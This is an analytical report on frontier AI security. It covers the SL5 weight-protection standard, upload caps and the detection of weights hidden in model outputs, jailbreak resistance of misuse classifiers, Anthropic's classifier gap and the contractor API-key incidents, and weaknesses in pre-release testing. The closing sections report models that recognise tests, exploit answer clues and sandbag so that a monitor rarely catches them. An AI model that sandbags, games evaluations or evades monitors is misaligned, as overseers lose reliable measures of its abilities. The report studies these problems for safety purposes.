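*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for SL5. About 100 specialists from AI companies, data centre operators and government worked on it. The first draft, from March 2026, has 43 controls (security requirements) in ten families, which follow a catalogue that US government agencies use.

| Family | Controls | Example |
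|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people must authorise critical operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs on machines with access to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity to one another before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Interlocking doors stop anyone from following a colleague inside |
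| Programme management | 1 | Security, legal and personnel staff run a joint insider-threat programme |
| Personnel security | 3 | The company screens staff again every 13 to 18 months |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts oblige chip makers to build in security features |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | The company inspects hardware for tampering and counterfeit parts |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
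| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips reject software without a valid digital signature |

These 43 measures are only the ones a company has to plan years ahead. A complete standard would also include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, such as the one the US military uses for secret data.

The design is a network with no outside connection, where small "weight enclaves", each within a single building, hold the weights. The Task Force has in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that still wanted to sell access would have to keep a less protected copy elsewhere.

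Buildings take years because every room connected to this network, including a research office in San Francisco, has to meet an adapted version of the US standard for handling secret intelligence. The rooms can't have windows unless safety codes require them, and they need soundproofed walls without gaps and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. Builders have to design much of this in from the start.

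Chips take even more planning, since a company has to persuade the manufacturer to add security features before the design is final. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can already protect data during computation, but they rely partly on the ordinary processor beside them, which an attacker might control. The protections on commercial chips also don't stop physical attacks.

The company also needs a pool of vetted staff. Only people at the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Private employers cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting will ever be good enough.

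The Task Force wants companies to be close enough to all this by 2028 or 2029 that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its engineers are now building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. But Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If they do, the models would need SL5 protection at least a year before companies were ready to switch to it.

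More money would not solve every part of the problem. For instance, the draft calls for companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but acknowledges that the best current methods fail against sophisticated attackers.

### Which measures slow researchers

Many of the controls would hardly affect researchers' daily work. Other staff would encrypt the traffic between chips, inspect new hardware and vet suppliers. Requiring a second signature for access to the weights would delay only the people who need that access, and a cap on outgoing data would matter little to someone who reads a few pages of results.

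The controls on software are much more burdensome. Suppose a researcher is studying the inner workings of a model, which requires the weights, and finds a mistake in a line of code. On an ordinary system, the researcher corrects the line and runs the program again a minute later. Inside a weight enclave, the company has to test and sign the new version first. A researcher may make dozens of such corrections a day. Since this kind of research helps check whether a model is safe, the rule would slow some safety work.

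Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by moving most experiments out of the enclaves. A model inside an enclave can propose an experiment, and less protected machines on the same isolated network can run the untested code in a sandbox. This would preserve much of the speed of automated research.

It may be harder to keep training a model across several sites. The draft does not allow direct network links between enclaves, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. One speculative idea is to have the sites train separately and exchange updates once a day by courier. Companies that now spread training over several sites might have to change their methods or build one enormous site.

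### Capping how fast data can leave

Model weights are far larger than most secrets, so a defender can slow their theft by capping how much data leaves. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy them in about 4.4 hours. If the hardware lets only 1 gigabyte out per day, the same theft takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, even if the thief controls every computer behind the cap.

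Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* in 2024. He estimated a 25 percent chance that they could cheaply force a thief to enter the data centre in person, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes an early version the company already uses.

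The main difficulty with capping outgoing data is that the cap must leave room for customers' answers. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day. A cap that high would let a thief take a 2-terabyte model in two days. A commenter on the post thinks the traffic may now be 1 to 10 terabytes a day at each data centre.

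Compression helps because it shrinks text much more than it shrinks weights. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict each word of an answer, so that the larger model had to send only the corrections. With small models adapted to different subjects, this reduced real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. When they asked the larger model to shorten its answers before compression, mathematics and programming answers shrank to about 3 percent of their original size.

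| Data allowed out | What it leaves room for | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Ordinary traffic with no special limit | 4.4 hours |
| 1 terabyte a day | Customers' answers, uncompressed | 2 days |
| 100 gigabytes a day | The same answers at a tenth of their size | 20 days |
| 30 gigabytes a day | The same answers, shortened first | 67 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | A model that only a few staff use | 2,000 days |

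A more extreme method lets the small model ask the large one ten yes-or-no questions, so the large model only has to send out ten bits. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the performance gap between the two models on easier problems but only 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, so the method is too unreliable for a commercial service.

In practice a thief would be slower than the table suggests. Using the whole connection would cut off every customer and the company would notice, so a careful thief would hide the weights inside normal answers. Inference verification checks whether a model's answers came from its weights, with no hidden data added. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested one version on four models. The method quickly caught the cruder attacks but missed some that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, even after 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per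 token, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would leak roughly a gigabyte a day. Stealing 2 terabytes would still take years at that rate, but a 20-character password would leak in about 4,000 words of output.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems, and that the cost of idle chips complicates decisions about containing an attack. A company in a close race will be especially reluctant to stop a training run because of a suspected attack.

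A thief can also store each weight in half a byte instead of two, with some loss of quality, which would reduce 2,000 days to 500. And a cap does not stop an intruder from running the model in place, or an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. A cap works best for a model that the company uses only internally, since little data then has to leave. An automated researcher would probably qualify if the company also kept most of its output inside.

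### Why research ideas are harder to protect

A cap on outbound data cannot contain a training method short enough to fit in an email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such ideas. Six had no direct equivalent in RAND's earlier work on weights, including drawing an employee into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former staff. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44, because these depend more on the company's carelessness than on the thief's skill.

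Ideas are harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few servers and make accessible to only a few people. An idea may be in code, documents, slides and the memory of everyone who has worked with it, and outsiders can sometimes infer it from how the finished product behaves. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

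Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who stole a year's worth of such ideas could therefore train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power, which would especially help a country short of chips.

The fourth level of protection for ideas includes strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. The fifth bans remote work on the protected ideas and includes living quarters on site. It also bars anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed that these measures would be costly but disagreed about whether the benefits justified them. Most experts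 from intelligence agencies considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

A company can choose a lower security level for its ideas than for its weights, such as SL2 for ideas and SL4 for weights. This is a good starting point for a developer with little time, because it protects the finished model without putting the whole research staff under SL4 restrictions. But a state with enough chips could still steal the ideas and use them to train its own model.

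### Anthropic's progress

Anthropic's roadmap gives a rare view of a company deciding how much security work to do and when. In April 2026, the company started two ambitious projects, a mock research environment with extreme security and a method for verifying inference. In May, Anthropic (2026) moved the first deadline from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It was also "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

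By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main systems under these conditions and run work on them to measure the lost productivity. It did not focus on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests it has become more hopeful since May. The verification prototype runs on its live service, and related work has already caught one harmless fault. The update gives no figure for lost productivity, which would be better evidence than any outside estimate of how much strong security slows a developer.

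Anthropic has two security goals left. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements. The list has covered the physical security of data centres since October. The company withholds some details, so outsiders can't tell how close this would bring it to SL4. The July deadline is later than the earliest date at which Anthropic thinks its models might automate research.

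The delay in May resulted from a choice between two kinds of security work, so it is poor evidence that racing weakened security. Over the next two years, difficulty probably explains most of the gap to SL5, since no company can yet buy suitable chips or move into a finished building. Racing probably does more to explain why companies started late and why they lack measures that they could order today but that would slow their researchers.

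### How long a delay is worth accepting

Better security can increase the lead a developer expects to keep, even if it slows research. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has a six-month lead and a 60 percent chance of losing its model to a state, which would reduce the lead to zero. Its expected lead is therefore 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months. Hardening its systems would cut the chance of theft to 10 percent but delay its research by *d* months, making the expected lead 0.9(6 − *d*). This is more than 2.4 months if the delay is shorter than about 3.3 months.

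This assumes that each month of delay costs one month of lead. Rivals might gain more if they use the time to hire the developer's staff or if their own research is speeding up. They would gain less if they depend on copying the leader, because they would slow down too. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 months |
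| Rivals gain 1.5 months for each month of delay | 2.2 months |
| Rivals gain 2 months for each month of delay | 1.7 months |
| Rivals gain half a month for each month of delay | 6.7 months |
| Hardening also slows research by 10 percent for a year afterwards | 2.1 months |
| Theft halves the lead instead of removing it | 1.6 months |
| The state can steal a similar model from a competitor, so the risk falls only to 45 percent | 1.6 months |

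The last row shows why a developer has less reason to harden its systems alone.

SL5 will take years to reach, much longer than a delay of two or three months, but only the time that researchers actually lose counts towards *d*. They can carry on working while the company puts up a building or waits for new chips. If the switch to SL5 took the planned six months and stopped all research, the harm would outweigh the benefit in every row except the one where rivals depend on the leader. If research continued at half speed, the switch would delay it by three months and just be worthwhile on the original assumptions.

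Anthropic's recent six-week pause, which was partly for weight security, would need to reduce the chance of theft by much less to be worthwhile. With the same invented lead and risk, cutting that chance from 60 percent to below about 48 percent would be enough.

A reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on LessWrong thinks stopping theft is probably good on balance, but takes seriously the argument that strong security makes joining the race safer and so encourages it.

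### Whether any security would hold

The calculation also holds only if hardening works. Some security specialists doubt that anyone can protect model weights in daily use against a top state for two years. A working model needs running machines, people to maintain them and a channel for its answers, and a spy could target any of these. These specialists also expect companies to refuse the strictest measures, such as complete isolation, and to adopt weaker substitutes while calling them equivalent.

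Supporters of SL5 reply that they aim only to make theft unlikely. One version of their goal is an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority operation fails over two years. Much weaker protection can also justify a delay. In the illustration, the developer should still accept up to two months if hardening reduced the chance of theft only from 60 to 40 percent. Thiergart expects that companies can at least make an attack far more expensive, which would help because even the most capable states can mount only a few operations of this size.

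For an ordinary model, defences may only need to hold until open-weight models catch up. Doubts about whether any defence can stop a determined state are more serious for an automated researcher. If those doubts are correct, a developer can keep such a model from a determined state only by not building it.

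## How well safeguards against misuse hold up

Good safeguards against misuse let developers sell models they might otherwise withhold. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to everyone else with extra classifiers that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) thinks that without these classifiers the model could significantly help well-resourced groups develop new biological or chemical weapons. The safety of releasing Fable 5 therefore depends heavily on how hard the classifiers are to bypass.

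### How the layers work

A request to Fable 5 has to come from an account in good standing. A classifier checks the request and the answer for protected subjects. If it detects one, Anthropic's apps fall back to a less capable Opus model and tell the user. Software using the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has opted for the fallback. Even if the classifier lets the request through, the model may refuse because of its training.

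Other safeguards work after the model has answered. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks, and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. Its bug bounty rewards people who report universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any dangerous request. Staff also vet customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block, and exempt them if the organisation is genuine, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure.

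Some models have fewer safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic still protected Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, with little more than refusal training and a way to report problems.

| Layer | Main weakness | On a downloaded or stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A disguised request can look harmless | The holder can train it away |
| Classifier | It blocks harmless work too, and it has to run on every route to the model | Absent |
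| Account checks | People use false identities and resellers | Absent |
| Monitoring after the fact | The user already has the answer | Absent |
| Bug bounty and watching forums | Finders may keep a jailbreak or sell it | Fixes never reach the copy |

Using both a classifier and refusal training stops more dangerous requests than using either alone, but the two tend to miss the same requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier misses 5 percent of dangerous requests and refusal training misses 20 percent. If they failed independently, only 1 percent of dangerous requests would get past both. The actual share would probably be higher, because a request disguised as vaccine research, for example, may get past both.

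Someone who needs 20 answers, and whose attempts get past the safeguards 5 percent of the time, will have to make about 400 attempts. About 380 of them will fail, giving the developer many chances to notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because nearly every attempt succeeds, so developers concentrate on finding universal ones. Mowshowitz has doubts about this focus. He agrees with Anthropic that long exchanges are probably more dangerous than single answers, but points out that someone stuck on one step may need only one answer. At the same 5 percent success rate, ten attempts give a 40 percent chance of getting it.

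### How much effort a jailbreak takes

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding jailbreaks was getting harder, at least for some models and some kinds of request. AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

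If finding a jailbreak took an expert several hours, most novices would be unable to find one themselves, but it would be little obstacle to an intelligence service or a criminal group that could hire the expert. Once somebody has posted a jailbreak, a novice can use it without any skill until the developer fixes the weakness. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers may therefore be able to replace some of the expert's time with computing power, which may make expert hours a poor measure of how strong safeguards are.

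Fable 5 did well in the tests that Anthropic ran or organised before its release (summarised in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*). Automated attackers, which could go back and try again whenever a safeguard blocked them, got help with hacking tasks 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak for more realistic ones. Participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked for a particular task.

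A bounty tests safeguards only against its participants, who may not be the most skilled attackers. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August risk report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. Matching AISI would therefore have been harder for Anthropic's own testers than matching the bounty participants, as they did in October.

Evidence from real misuse is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological misuse. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. But Fable 5 was available for only about the last three months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

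### Eleven months without classifiers

A classifier can protect against misuse only where it runs, however well it resists jailbreaks. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside workers help train and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

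Workers on these platforms compare answers, test the models for safety and sometimes attack them. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic left vetting to outside vendors, many of which had no screening that would stop even a person with basic training who wanted to make a known type of weapon. The ASL-3 protections exist mainly to stop such people, and Anthropic thinks one of them could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

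The cause was a single flag, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off blocking and was carried by traffic from the feedback platforms. The flag also turned off logging, so a dangerous request was neither blocked nor seen by a reviewer. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, recommends keeping the controls for blocking and logging separate, and regularly sending a known dangerous request through each route to confirm that the filter still catches it.

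Anthropic already had something close to such a test. Red-teamers on the platforms were asking for dangerous biological content, and working classifiers should have blocked some of it. Apparently nobody noticed that the classifiers never blocked anything. The red-teamers may have been testing the model's own refusals and not expected a classifier.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

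- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises
- 62 came from neither

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered topics that could be useful for either research or a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

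Anthropic is probably right that little or no harm resulted, because 62 transcripts is very few for 50,000 people and the workers had no obvious way of knowing that the classifiers were off. But that conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised danger, since no human would have read a cleverly disguised conversation that it failed to flag.

The gap did more damage to the company's risk assessment. In February Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapon as "very low but not negligible", without considering the feedback platforms. In August it changed the February rating to low, and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist. It also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but that was because of how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz thinks the possibility of similar mistakes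 is the right thing to worry about. Anthropic gave the February rating sincerely but was wrong about which protections were running, so outsiders have reason to treat any developer's rating of itself with some caution.

### Contractors with a key

In April 2026, a tip from outside the company revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use the models, and were using the models for things outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was otherwise offering only to trusted defenders. The biological classifiers were not blocking anything there either.

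Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reports that the contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to be making weapons, and worries far more that they were collecting answers for distillation.

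None of these contractors needed a jailbreak. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers were off. Published tests measure how well a classifier resists attack but can't show whether it runs everywhere it should. To check that, a developer needs a complete list of the ways people can access its models, including those for staff, vendors and testers, and has to keep checking each one.

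### The price of wrong blocks

Customers rarely see a safeguard miss a dangerous request, but they notice when it blocks one of their own. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and blocks only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it catches 9 or 10 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 999 of every 1,000 blocks are mistakes.

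This also makes it hard to follow up on the blocks. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the developer would need about 100 reviewers to read a day's worth, and nearly all of them would be innocent. So the developer has to use another, more careful classifier to pick out the few blocks that people should look at.

A developer that wants 85 percent fewer wrong blocks can either loosen its existing classifier to block only the most suspicious requests or train a better one.

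| | Harmless requests blocked each day | Dangerous requests missed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10,000 | About 180 |
| Same classifier, loosened to catch 90 percent | 1,500 | 365 |
| Better classifier that still catches 95 percent | 1,500 | About 180 |

Customers would be equally happy with either change, because they can't see the missed requests. Competition gives a developer a strong reason to reduce wrong blocks but very little reason to do it the expensive way.

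Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, so even someone who asked what a lab result meant might get an answer from a weaker model. On 7 August, about two months later, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced fallbacks to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

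Anthropic explains that harmful and beneficial work in biology can look very similar. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Waiting to train and test a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Anthropic thought misuse in this field could be catastrophic, so it started with a very broad classifier instead and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users.

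To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the rules. It checked that the new version would still generally block harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. Questions to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

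This looks more like the last row of the table than the middle one, since Anthropic retrained the classifier. But Anthropic also reduced a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless questions that it had blocked as a precaution. As Anthropic points out, sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so some of their questions could fall within that band. The company published the drop in fallbacks but gave no figure for the dangerous requests each version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

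Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to its models with more permissive safeguards. This avoids loosening the classifier for everyone, but it makes preventing misuse depend more on checking who the users are. The vendors' weak screening shows that such checks can fail badly when a company leaves them to others.

Competition can also strengthen a safeguard. Distillation directly helps a developer's competitors, and Fable 5 has classifiers that look for it and for attempts to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. If those figures hold up, the company has made large gains within months on a problem that it has both safety and commercial reasons to solve. Developers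 have less commercial reason to stop would-be poisoners, since blocking one more doesn't win them customers.

### Differences between developers

Most of the detailed evidence is about Anthropic, partly because it publishes more about its failures. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have similar gaps that they have not found or reported, so Anthropic's longer list of known failures doesn't show that its safeguards are worse.

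Independent comparisons reveal little about particular companies. AISI's December 2025 report covered two years of testing but presented the results in aggregate. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the level of protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. A developer could therefore protect well against biological weapons misuse and badly against another kind, which a single overall ranking would hide. The results are also a year old and predate the strongest models now on sale.

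The difference between closed and open-weight models is much clearer. Fasano and colleagues usually got past the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.3 with simple techniques, while attacks on the closed Fable 5 seldom succeeded. The two models were tested differently, and Anthropic's staff ran both sets of tests. Even a much better result for GLM-5.3 would mean little, because its users can remove the refusals and so don't need a jailbreak.

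Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after a model's weights are public, because there is no filter for the user to switch off. In October 2026 AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models, which are AI tools for biologists. It found that the method was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning (further training on new data). A user who has the missing material may be able to add it back this way. The method would therefore hold up better against novices than against a trained biologist with a suitable dataset.

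### Haste or ordinary error

Fable 5's launch is the best-documented case of haste. Anthropic wrote in June that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and would improve their precision afterwards. The imprecise classifiers inconvenienced people with harmless questions. A developer in a hurry can therefore make its safeguards too strict at first, if it is willing to annoy customers for a while. Competition for customers may have influenced how soon Anthropic narrowed the classifier, but Anthropic had already announced at launch that it planned to do so.

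AISI found jailbreaks for every system it tested, probably more because jailbreaks are hard to prevent than because developers rushed. If careful developers had a reliable defence, AISI should have met at least one system it could not break. Haste might still explain some of the differences between companies, since a developer that delays a release has more time to find and fix weaknesses.

The misapplied flag was an ordinary mistake that companies without rivals make too. The reason nobody noticed it for eleven months is less clear. Anthropic may have been releasing models so quickly that nobody went back to check an existing route. The gap also dates from the first release with the new protections, which would fit a rushed introduction. But Anthropic has said that it introduced those protections before it was sure that any model needed them, and in any large system, a fault that also disables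 the alerts meant to reveal it can go unnoticed for a long time.

The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's decisions to leave the feedback platforms out of its February assessment and to rely on vendors to screen 50,000 people. Screening them itself would have been slow and expensive, so a company under less pressure might have done it. But even a company under no pressure might have seen these workers as its own staff and never thought of them as a risk.

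Internal records could settle some of this, for example by showing that a manager had postponed an engineer's proposed check to meet a release date. If another developer that releases models slowly had gaps just as long, ordinary error would be the better explanation. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same ones, but by mid-August none had published what it found.

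## Whether dangerous abilities are tested before release

Before release, testers have to get nearly as much out of the model as a skilled and patient person could, because a user may later find any dangerous ability they missed.

### What a full evaluation needs

Testers need the finished or nearly finished model, because training can change its abilities until shortly before release. They also need a version that doesn't refuse questions. Refusing a question about viruses gets the same score as answering it wrong, so developers often prepare a "helpful-only" version and switch off the classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on abilities and safeguards released with the company's new top model in September, reports that OpenAI gave such a version to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. When OpenAI tested the ordinary version on one set of biology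 questions, counting refusals as correct answers raised the score from 63 to 90 percent, above the experts' score of 80 percent.

Drawing out a model's full ability also takes tools, computing power and time. OpenAI's specialists had Astra, with up to 64 helper agents, look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turn them into a working attack. After 29 hours, Astra broke a copy of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official version. A tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because longer runs or better tools might reveal more.

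A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is hard to interpret without a comparison. For a test on faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the same questions as the model. For some newer tests, it chose the score that counts as dangerous after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so that threshold is an informed guess.

Outside testers matter because a developer has a commercial interest in a reassuring result and may overlook its own mistakes. They can find many problems if they have enough time. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

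### How long testers get

The best-known evidence of shortened testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, and that a tester at the time thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

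Part of this reduction may be harmless. Automated tests can do in hours what people once did by hand, and a small update to a familiar model needs less study than GPT-4 did. But automation does little to shorten a laboratory trial that measures how much a model helps novices.

In 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without publishing its safety document first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. The tests may still have been done on time, but without these documents outsiders couldn't check, even though people were already using the models.

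OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026, the day of the release. It revised the card several times that month, partly to explain the limits of its behavioural tests and partly to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

Outside testers still had little time with Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version and fast access to its written reasoning on only two of those days. AISI reported that limited time reduced the depth of its work on whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving. AISI could not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, although these come closest to how people use the model.

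OpenAI had announced on 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, that Astra might be exceptionally dangerous in cybersecurity. The company used this time to strengthen its protections but gave Apollo no more than three days. One explanation is that a near-final version exists only shortly before the planned release. OpenAI could still have postponed the release again once that version was ready, and a company without close rivals would have lost much less by doing so. The short window therefore fits the racing account better than the overall delay does.

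### Tests that models have outgrown

More time for testing would not help if a test is saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is stronger. OpenAI has retired two cyber tests for this reason. Astra then scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known browser flaws, even on the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried.

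That score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, but such a test has to be rebuilt for each new model.

Tests can also contain clues to their answers. In one biology test, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of Astra had worked out the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". It has retired that test too.

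Anthropic has had the same trouble measuring whether its models can automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that models had saturated most of the company's tests by February 2026. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Sixteen opinions from inside the company are weak grounds for calling a catastrophic risk very low, although employees who use the model every day can notice things that a test misses.

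In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card. In August it was less confident still. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

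### Models that suspect a test

Apollo found written signs that Astra suspected it was being tested in 41 percent of runs at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5 had shown such signs in 28 percent of runs at the first setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

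Suppose a model would do something harmful in 2 percent of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test. Testers will measure a rate of 1 percent if it suspects half of the test runs, and zero if it suspects all of them. Running the test for another month would only make them more confident in the wrong number.

More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents and had Astra continue each one, with another model simulating the tools. Astra mentioned being tested in about 10 percent of these runs. It took serious unauthorised actions about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. This method works well for studying ordinary office behaviour but is less informative about rare and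 dangerous abilities, since few employees ask coding agents for help with weapons.

A model might fail tests for dangerous abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 85 to 69 percent when OpenAI told it to do this. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

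Astra did this only because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment is not evidence that it hid anything in its real evaluations. But OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. This makes a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation less reassuring than it was a year ago, though it does not make a high score any less alarming.

### Use that begins before any release

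Testing a model before release protects customers and the public, but a developer's own staff often start using it earlier. Anthropic's employees use Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that they use Model 2 to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. If a model is never released, its release tests never become due, even though someone could steal it and it could sabotage the company's work.

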